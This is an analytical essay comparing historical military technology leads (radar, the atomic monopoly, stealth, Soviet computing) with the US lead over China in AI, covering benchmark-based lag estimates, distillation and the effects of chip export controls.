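The four views rest on different guesses about how long a lead in AI would last and what its holder would do with it. Governments have held leads in other military technologies for months or for decades, and those cases are a rough test of the guesses.

Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, tried to measure three of these leads: British early-warning radar, American atomic weapons and American stealth aircraft. Mark Brow, a US Air Force intelligence officer, wrote the study as a thesis at an Air Force school, so it doesn't state official policy. For each lead, he examined the political context, each side's scientific and industrial resources, how well the leader kept its secrets, and how well the armed forces built the technology into their organisation and strategy, which he calls systemic integration.

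### Radar, the bomb and stealth

Britain's lead in radar lasted about nine months, in 1940, and came from how it used radar more than from the technology. By 1938 Germany had a radar called Freya that was more accurate than Britain's Chain Home stations. But the British remembered the air raids of the First World War and knew exactly what they wanted radar for. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, linked the stations to a control system that sent fighters towards incoming bombers, so his pilots could wait on the ground instead of patrolling. Each German unit relied on its own radars. The Germans picked up Chain Home's signals, but their signals chief couldn't believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. Britain lost its advantage once Allied bombers began attacking Germany and the Germans organised an air-defence network of their own.

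Brow gives the atomic lead less than five years and the stealth lead nearly twenty. In the early 1970s most designers thought it was pointless to make aircraft reflect less radar. The range at which a radar detects an aircraft depends on the fourth root of the reflection, so halving the range requires cutting the reflection to a sixteenth. Engineers at Lockheed found a way to cut it by factors of hundreds or thousands, with help from a Soviet physicist's paper that US intelligence had translated in 1971. The Pentagon then hid the whole programme. One of the engineers told an interviewer that the secrecy also kept rivals from learning that the problem could be solved. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2% of the attack sorties and hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets.

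Brow concludes that integration and an unstable political environment matter most to how long a lead lasts. He treats industrial strength as a precondition and thinks secrecy adds only a little time. He expects leads to be short when two great powers watch each other closely, and he attributes the long stealth lead partly to the collapse of the Soviet Union, the rival stealth was meant to counter.

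The durations are less reliable than they look, because Brow uses a different rule each time to decide when a lead ended. Brow ends the atomic lead with a single Soviet test, and the stealth lead in 2002, when a Washington think tank published its first papers on how China and Russia might keep American forces at a distance. The stealth lead would be much longer if counted until a rival matched the capability, since the F-117 entered service in secret in 1983 and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. Brow also chose three famous successes and left out, for example, the American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines.

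His measure of national strength also has a problem, because in two of the three cases the country with the lower score had the lead. The measure combines a country's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, steel production, energy use, population and city dwellers. Britain scored 0.094 in 1940, while Germany scored 0.171. In the 1980s the United States scored 0.12 to 0.13 and the Soviet Union 0.16 to 0.17.

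### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. It was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet test of August 1949. Most American forecasts had put the Soviet bomb later. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, were more accurate, saying in a September 1945 statement quoted by Brow that the bomb had required no new fundamental principles and that other countries could probably build one within a few years.

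In May and June 1945, Groves had consulted executives of the companies that had built the Manhattan Project's factories, who should have been able to judge how quickly the Soviets could build their own. An official at DuPont told him Soviet mechanics were so poor that they let machinery "pound itself to death". A vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a uranium plant like the one at Oak Ridge, which pumped gas through more than five million delicate barriers.

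But DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said that a plutonium plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years if they had the basic plans. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so his estimate was the relevant one, and it was about right. Groves seems to have paid more attention to the executives' contempt for Soviet industry than to their numbers. In June 1948, 14 months before the first Soviet test, he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in under a decade even with complete blueprints.

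Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. A follower can skip the leader's failed experiments, and Stalin had told his scientists to build the bomb quickly, whatever the cost. Groves had tried to secure the world's best uranium ore for the United States and Britain, but the Soviets found enough in places they controlled, including eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia.

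Spies also helped the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was one of at least two Soviet agents there by January 1945. Soviet scientists had learned about plutonium early in 1943, more than two years before the Nagasaki bomb revealed it to everyone else. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, notes that the Americans also published a description of their methods. Brow thinks the Soviets would have succeeded without spies, but somewhat later. If spying saved them two years, the monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1951, still well short of Groves's forecast.

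### What the United States did with four years

The United States made one serious attempt to turn its atomic monopoly into a permanent arrangement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and inspect for violations. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

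Weapons and Warfare calls the offer generous but explains why Moscow distrusted it. The plan would have obstructed the Soviet programme early on, while the Americans might later have found a way to keep their arsenal. Even if they gave it up, they would still have known how to build another. Moscow couldn't have enforced the American promise, so this is another case of the commitment problem.

A better offer might not have worked. Stalin had decided before Japan formally surrendered that he must have the bomb. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, quoted by Brow, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American restraint on the hydrogen bomb as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Proposals such as Lifland's, in which an American pause in AI research would show China that the United States is serious, could fail for the same reason. But Stalin's government was unusually suspicious,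 and China's present leaders may react differently.

Some senior American officials wanted to keep the nuclear monopoly by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb. Truman's administration rejected this. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread in Washington and continued after the Soviet test. The title refers to the American nuclear advantage, which officials expected to lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. By that reasoning, if a showdown had to come, it was better to have it soon. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. By the end of 1954, official policy had ruled out preventive war.

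The United States had military as well as moral reasons for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The American arsenal became much stronger after the monopoly ended. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. In 1960 the United States had 3,127 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 354.

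The Soviet test in 1949 ended the American lead in building a bomb, but the capability gap kept growing for years, so a Soviet planner in 1950 could not have assumed that the test had made his country safe. Brow thinks the American advantage ended once both sides had the bomb, since each could then expect retaliation, but Trachtenberg's history suggests it lasted longer. He argues that Washington avoided escalating the Korean War in 1950 and 1951, when it felt weak, and became more willing to escalate as its build-up took effect.

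The Soviet test also made the Americans build faster. When Truman was deciding whether to build the hydrogen bomb, he asked if the Soviets could make one. His advisers said they could, and he replied that "we have no choice." Between February and April 1950, a State Department team under Paul Nitze drafted *NSC-68*, a strategy paper that called for a large military build-up.

The four-year American atomic monopoly offset the huge Soviet army in Europe, and Brow credits it with giving Truman the confidence to resist the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, though it hadn't deterred Stalin from starting the blockade. But it mostly postponed the risk, because the United States came out of it without an agreement on atomic weapons and then had no rules for managing its competition with a nuclear-armed rival.

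### Hydrogen bombs and multiple warheads

The Soviets matched later American nuclear advances within four years.

| Capability | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First thermonuclear test | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| First two-stage thermonuclear test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| First missiles with independently targeted warheads in service | 1970 | 1974 | 4 years |

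The hydrogen bomb has two rows because the length of the lead depends on what counts as a match. Brow gives the lag as nine months and takes it as a sign that the Soviets were copying faster. But the Soviet bomb of 1953 had a simpler design and a much smaller yield than the American device of 1952. The Soviets did not test a two-stage bomb until 1955. This type uses one nuclear explosion to set off another and can be made far more powerful. The 1952 American device, however, was as big as a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it.

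The last row concerns missiles whose warheads can each hit a different target. The United States had them first, but they suited the Soviet Union better because its land-based missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the American land-based force had about 2,200 warheads when the United States finished deploying these missiles in the mid-1970s, and that by 1979 the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 on its multiple-warhead missiles alone. A leader can therefore lose by introducing an invention that helps its rival more once the rival has it too.

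### How the Soviet Union fell behind in computing

In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told an American visitor that his country couldn't equal the quality of American weapons "for a generation or two". He explained that modern weapons depended on computers and that the Soviet Union didn't have one in every office of its defence ministry. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) recounts the conversation and explains how the Soviets fell behind.

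The Soviets caused much of the damage themselves. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who ran a military computing centre, proposed connecting computers across the country and letting civilian planners share the military's systems. The defence ministry dismissed him, and he lost his party membership. Rival ministries hid their work from each other. In 1970 the state planned a 260% increase in computer production, which the industry couldn't deliver. The industry had been copying IBM's System/360, a design from 1964. During the détente of the 1970s, the government turned to buying and stealing Western machines, then gave up most independent development.

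Copying kept the Soviet Union behind in a fast-moving field, because American companies were designing the next generation of computers while Soviet engineers worked out how to reproduce one generation of IBM machines. The United States and its allies also restricted sales of more than 500 kinds of goods to the Soviet bloc. A panel led by J. Fred Bucy argued in 1976 that controlling know-how mattered more than controlling machines, because the Soviets might learn to design computers by operating and maintaining good ones. The embargo probably widened the gap, but the Soviets also had no strong commercial industry to fall back on when it tightened. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, noted that the Soviets never matched American military technology and warned that "the same may not be true for China."

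### Why stolen designs may not be enough

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) attribute long leads more generally to the complexity of advanced weapons, which they argue now prevents a rising state from saving time and money by copying the leader's research. Many scholars had assumed that rising states had this "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's response to the battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain introduced in 1906, with China's efforts to match American fighters. Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years, while China was still struggling to build fighters as good as American ones, despite spying and having access to a global economy.

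A machine's complexity grows faster than its number of parts. A machine with ten components has 45 pairs that might interfere, and one with 100 has 4,950. Engineers learn to manage these interactions by building and testing, and much of what they learn never gets written down. An article in War on the Rocks quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

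Jet engines are the best example of a technology that is hard to copy. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) says that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. At that rate per flight, 300 aircraft flying 100 times a year would suffer 30 engine failures annually. A thief can copy the shape of a turbine blade, but making the engine reliable enough takes years of work on materials and manufacturing.

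Complexity may not explain all of the delay. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that export controls and patents also hold back countries such as China, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. For example, China long bought Russian engines for its fighters, which let it field aircraft before it had mastered the hardest component.

China's air force has also changed a great deal since 2019. Air Power Asia's *USA vs Chinese Air Power* (2025) reports that China has 300 J-20s, that annual production has risen from 30 to 100, and that a new Chinese engine, the WS-15, is replacing Russian ones. FlightGlobal reports that in December 2024 China began testing two tailless designs that the Pentagon considers sixth-generation fighters and thinks could be in service by 2035. Janes counted nine new types of crewed aircraft over a parade in Beijing.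 A former intelligence analyst writing for the Lowy Institute (2025) says that outsiders have generally underestimated the pace of Chinese military change.

The number of aircraft doesn't measure their quality, and the J-20 has no known combat record. According to 19FortyFive, American engines are still better, especially in reliability during sustained use, but their lead is shrinking. Air Power Asia also describes China as far behind in bombers. The United States has flown the stealthy B-2 since 1989 and is now building its successor.

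Gilli and Gilli therefore look right that copying is slow, but too pessimistic about how close the copier can eventually get. The American F-22, the closest counterpart to the J-20, entered service in 2005, so China took about 12 years to field a comparable fighter. That is three times as long as the atomic monopoly lasted. But a state that assumed during those years that its rival couldn't catch up would have been badly surprised. An expert quoted in RUSI's *China’s military might threatens western air supremacy in Pacific* (2026) thinks Western countries did assume something like this.

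### Leads that were about to vanish

Governments have also overestimated their rivals. In 1971 the Pentagon's research office claimed that the Soviet Union was spending $3 billion a year more than the United States on military research. It warned that if this continued, the American technological lead of two to three years could disappear or even become a lag by 1976.

The General Accounting Office (1971), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon had estimated the supposed Soviet advantage. Intelligence analysts started with the Soviet science budget and converted it into dollars at $2 to the rouble, but experts used rates from $1.30 to $3.50. The Pentagon's estimate of $13 billion for secret Soviet research in 1968 could therefore have been anywhere from $8.5 billion to $23 billion, a range almost five times as large as the supposed advantage.

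Officials checked the spending figures against a comparison of about 100 weapons systems, which showed the United States two to three years ahead in both 1960 and 1968. Because the lead hadn't changed, they reasoned that the United States and the Soviet Union must have made about the same effort. But they also indicated that they would adjust the exchange rate to fit the weapons they observed, so the check was much less independent than it seemed. The auditors weren't allowed to see the intelligence behind the estimates. Seven years after the lead was supposed to disappear, Ogarkov was saying that the Soviet Union needed a generation or two to catch up.

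A second scare began in the late 1970s, when many American experts thought Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy almost all American land-based missiles in their silos. They called the years until new American missiles arrived a "window of vulnerability".

The calculation depended on accuracy, which analysts measure by the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. US intelligence apparently took them for a new generation and put their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres. Podvig found from Soviet archives that it was 350 to 400 metres. A warhead's effectiveness against a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of this distance, so at 375 metres instead of 250, the missiles were less than half as effective as the Americans believed.

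US intelligence projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silo-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Podvig calculated that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991, ten years after American analysts thought it had. Even a perfect strike on the silos would have left American submarines and bombers able to destroy more than 70% of the Soviet economy. Fear of such a strike still helped to justify the MX and Trident II missiles and eventually President Reagan's missile defence programme.

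In this case the mistaken side built weapons instead of attacking. A government that made the same error about a rival's AI, and believed it had only months to act, might be more dangerous. Analysts today can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, which nobody in Washington could do with a Soviet missile, but they can't test the models that a rival keeps secret.

### Where AI fits

Like the atomic bomb, AI models spread through published science, spies and the knowledge that they can be built, but a thief could copy a model much more easily. Groves boasted that the plans for Oak Ridge would weigh more than 230 tons, and a thief who had them would still have needed to build the factories. The weights of a frontier model would fit in a suitcase and are ready to run, so a thief would need the makers' unwritten knowledge only to improve the model.

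Advanced chips are more like jet engines, because making them takes extreme precision and long experience on the factory floor. Distillation resembles the Soviet copying of IBM. A company that relied entirely on distillation would probably stay a step behind, but Chinese AI companies, unlike the Soviet computer industry, haven't abandoned their own research.

Radar may be the closest parallel for armed forces that use AI. Germany had better radar equipment but lost the advantage to an opponent with a clear purpose and a working organisation. If two countries' models are only months apart, a similar difference in organisation could easily matter more than the difference in models.

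The secrecy that protected stealth is hard to repeat with AI, because AI companies need customers and investors, so they announce what their models can do. A government could still hide a military system, or a company could keep its best model for its own research. The lead would then last longer, partly because rivals wouldn't know there was anything to copy.

The atomic monopoly is also a doubtful guide because AI may lack a threshold that nuclear weapons had. Once the Soviet Union could reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, having fewer weapons mattered much less. AI might have a similar threshold if, for example, a slightly weaker model can patch software well enough to keep a stronger one out. If there is no such threshold, a country that stays six months behind will remain exposed for as long as the competition lasts.

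## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and what chip controls change

American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures cover models released up to December 2025. Estimates for 2026 range from about three to eight months, depending on the source and method.

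### Turning test scores into months

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures China's lag by how much earlier an American model reached the same score. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, just above the 144.0 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, so China was about four months behind. In December, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about the same as Qwen3, at 144.6, while Google's newest model had reached 154. China was then about eight months behind.

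Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so this is close to a second measure of the Chinese lag, over a later period.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses its own set of tests. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the American leaders. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July it rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with an American model from December 2025. The lag was about six months, because GLM-5.2 was already leading a programming ranking by June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). NIST then placed GLM-5.3 about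 four months behind.

The newest figures are less favourable to China. At the end of November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

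Other sources measure the gap as a percentage rather than in months. ChinaTechNews reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year. War on the Rocks cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | Result |
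|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months, from release dates |
| NIST | 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the frontier | About 4 months |
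| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 against 65 points |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Scores on a public ranking | 6% |
| Stanford, in War on the Rocks | 2026 | Ratings from users' votes | 2.7% |

### Why the results differ

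Much of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. It drops when a Chinese company releases a strong model, then grows by a month every month until the next such release.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that counting from the American model just above makes the lag look shorter, while counting from the one just below makes it look longer. He prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines. The choice of method can change the estimate a lot. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models equals seven months, but Epoch's own count for the same models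 is four.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3 extends about 3 points either side of its score, equivalent to nearly three months of progress. The difference between a four-month lag and a six-month one may therefore be due only to uncertainty in the scores.

The percentages are the least useful figures. Arena turns votes into ratings, as in chess, and the best models are rated around 1,500. A 2.7% gap is therefore about 40 points, meaning people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage would shrink and nothing else would change. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a record-low gap of about 3% in October. Weeks later, Artificial Analysis had the best Chinese model 18 points behind.

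Together, the measurements suggest that Chinese models have trailed American ones by roughly half a year since 2023, with large swings. Recorded Future, a security company, estimated three to six months in 2025, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave the same range in late 2026. Qian reasonably complains that American commentators kept announcing that China was catching up while evaluations kept showing it months behind.

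The lag may have begun to grow in the autumn of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports a projection that it could reach nine months. Shortly before the November scores, however, Artificial Analysis changed its index, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Part of the 18-point gap comes from that change.

The faster models improve, the larger the capability gap that a seven-month lag creates. At the present pace of 14 points a year, the gap is about 8 points. Epoch puts the pace at 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. If the whole frontier moved that slowly, the gap would be only 3.5 points.

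All these measurements show how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. A military planner would rather know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 was about 9 points behind Google's best model. China would need eight months to gain those points at the frontier's usual pace, but 16 months if a shortage of chips halved that pace.

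### What the tests miss

Epoch dates each model from its public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. Chinese companies seem to release theirs sooner, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. A comparison of released models would also miss GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, and any model that the Chinese government had kept secret. China's chip shortage makes it unlikely that the country has a hidden model far better than its public ones, but no public test can rule it out.

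Distillation may also make Chinese models look better than they are. CNAS (2026) points out that a developer that trains on a rival's answers can choose questions that target specific skills. Those may be the skills that benchmarks measure. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are closest to American ones at programming with little supervision, which is also where Chinese companies appear to have copied most. An American company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers still see the code the model writes and can test whether it works.

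Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the model of that name has genuine benchmark scores but is probably narrower than the best American models. It also says many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. American scores have the same weakness, so the true lag isn't necessarily much longer than the measured one.

In a long conflict, the origin of a capability matters as well as its level. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and spying. If a war cut off the American part, China would keep every model it had already trained. But it would have to build new models with the homegrown part alone, which no benchmark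 measures separately.

The tests are also a poor measure of military ability. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. A good score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model can recognise a camouflaged missile launcher in a blurred image, or plan a supply route while an enemy feeds it false reports. On easy tasks, the gap can disappear. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The main difference was the price: $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 for a model from Alibaba. An army with many simple tasks might reasonably prefer the cheap model.

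### What China can buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, began reviewing export applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a third party in the United States has to test the chips, the government collects a 25% tariff on them, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive for use in the United States. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and the United States never approved the generation in between for sale to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

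*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese companies had American licences to buy the H200 but that deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China's government had approved them case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also reported that each company apparently had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the Chinese mainland.

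Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that several large companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these products to China, without giving a reason or saying whether it would start again. American licensing policy still allows H200 sales, so in 2026 the Chinese government kept out far more of these chips than the American government did.

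An unknown number of chips also reach China through smuggling. US authorities are investigating a company over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Smuggled chips don't appear in sales figures, so any estimate of China's total compute is rough.

### Rented and homemade compute

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began selling computing time to China. The October 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't clearly mention renting. BIS now claims the rules always covered it.

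On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that explicitly covers renting. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a large training run among several sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says most shipments to Brazil and the four Asian countries now also need a licence.

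The limit still allows a small Chinese laboratory to train a model like the good ones of 2025, but not to compete in the largest training runs. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If 750 H100s run at 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would finish that in a little over five months. They would need more than 50 years to train xAI's Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

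Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, a period that ends in February 2027. It is too early to see the effect in test scores. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases because it lacks chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

China's other option is to make its own chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs about 35 × 10¹⁵ on comparable work, so China would need 17 or 18 Huawei chips to match one Rubin. Rubin also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. Chips that train a model together spend much of their time exchanging data, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's newer system for linking chips had less than half the capacity of Nvidia's,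 though it improved on Huawei's older one.

China has the electricity to run more chips, but making them is hard. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that Huawei's best chips relied on silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC gets a smaller share of working chips than TSMC does, and its chips perform worse. To catch up, SMIC would need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only one company, in the Netherlands, has built. The AI Futures Project forecast that China could not make enough of its own compute to matter by 2027.

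### What a compute advantage is worth in time

Suppose that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and that better methods make each unit of computation three times as productive. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If a rival always has *R* times less compute than the leader, its models are as good as the leader's were *t* years ago, where 15ᵗ = *R*, so

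t = ln R / ln 15

A tenfold compute advantage equals a lead of ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. By the same formula, that is a lead of 12 months. The institute's own method gives 13 months.

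Fivefold annual growth in training compute may be a little high. Epoch estimates that training compute rose from 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in July 2025, or about fourfold a year. Compute for OpenAI's own models grew much more slowly, at 1.6-fold a year, with GPT-5 using about three times as much as GPT-4. Better methods are estimated to halve the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold improvement a year.

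| Growth in training compute | Improvement in methods | Tenfold advantage | 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10 months | 12 months |
| 4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 12 months | 14 months |
| 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 18 months | 21 months |

Every figure in the table is longer than the measured lag of about half a year. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks shortens the 13-month lag by about six and a half months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by Hindustan Times, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

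The evidence for this is thin. The institute relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with small models. In one experiment, Hindustan Times reports, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. A weak model can improve a great deal by training on a much stronger model's output, but a large Chinese model that is already close to the American frontier probably has less to gain. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps Chinese laboratories but is not their main source of progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes other ways ideas spread. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

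The 16-fold advantage may also overstate the difference between individual models. Several competing American companies split that compute and use much of it to serve customers. Epoch's speculative estimates suggest that GPT-5 used only 4.4 times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. An advantage of that size corresponds to a lead of six and a half months, which matches the measured lag without any distillation. But the ratio depends heavily on which models are compared, and Grok 4 used an estimated 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max.

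Training compute is only a loose guide to ability. Grok 3 used about 83 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out nine months later and scored 6 points higher. If better methods improve efficiency threefold a year, they would account for a factor of only 2.3 over nine months. Kimi was also trained to reason at length, and it may have learned from American models. The formula is better for roughly estimating the effect of a change in compute than for explaining where each country stands now.

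By the same formula, halving China's compute would lengthen the lag by about three months, and doubling it would shorten the lag by the same amount. Controls have a larger effect if they slow the growth of China's compute year after year. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute only twofold, the lag would lengthen by about four months every year. It would stop lengthening once China's compute grew as fast as America's, even if China still had much less.

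Models need compute to run as well as to train, so a lag in months doesn't capture the full value of having more compute. If two countries had the same model, the one with 16 times the compute could run about 16 times as many copies.

### Whether controls lengthen the lead or build up a rival industry

The case for controls is that Chinese companies lack chips more than anything else. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House of Representatives committee that Chinese laboratories, especially the start-ups, were short of compute because of export controls and limited capital. Anthropic, which has an interest in hindering its Chinese competitors, credits the controls with helping to give democracies their lead in compute. The reported delays at Z.ai fit this view. But the controls may not explain the whole shortage, because a company with too little capital to buy more chips would still be short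 of them if Washington lifted every control.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". On this view, Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which uses the income to improve its chips. James reports that Chinese chips had already taken over much of the home market by the time the first H200s arrived. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips. The rewrite is expensive, but once it is done DeepSeek will have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington changes its policy. Nvidia gained from the sales Huang was defending, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

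The H200 case is a partial test of whether selling American chips keeps China dependent. If it does, Beijing should have been willing to go without them and Washington should have been eager to sell. Beijing did block most of the imports, when its companies badly needed compute. This partly supports Huang's opponents, because it suggests that China will build its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to compete. But Beijing may have become determined to do so only because the 2022 controls showed that Washington could cut off the supply. If so, the controls did speed up the development of a Chinese supply chain, and relaxing them in 2026 came too late to reverse it.

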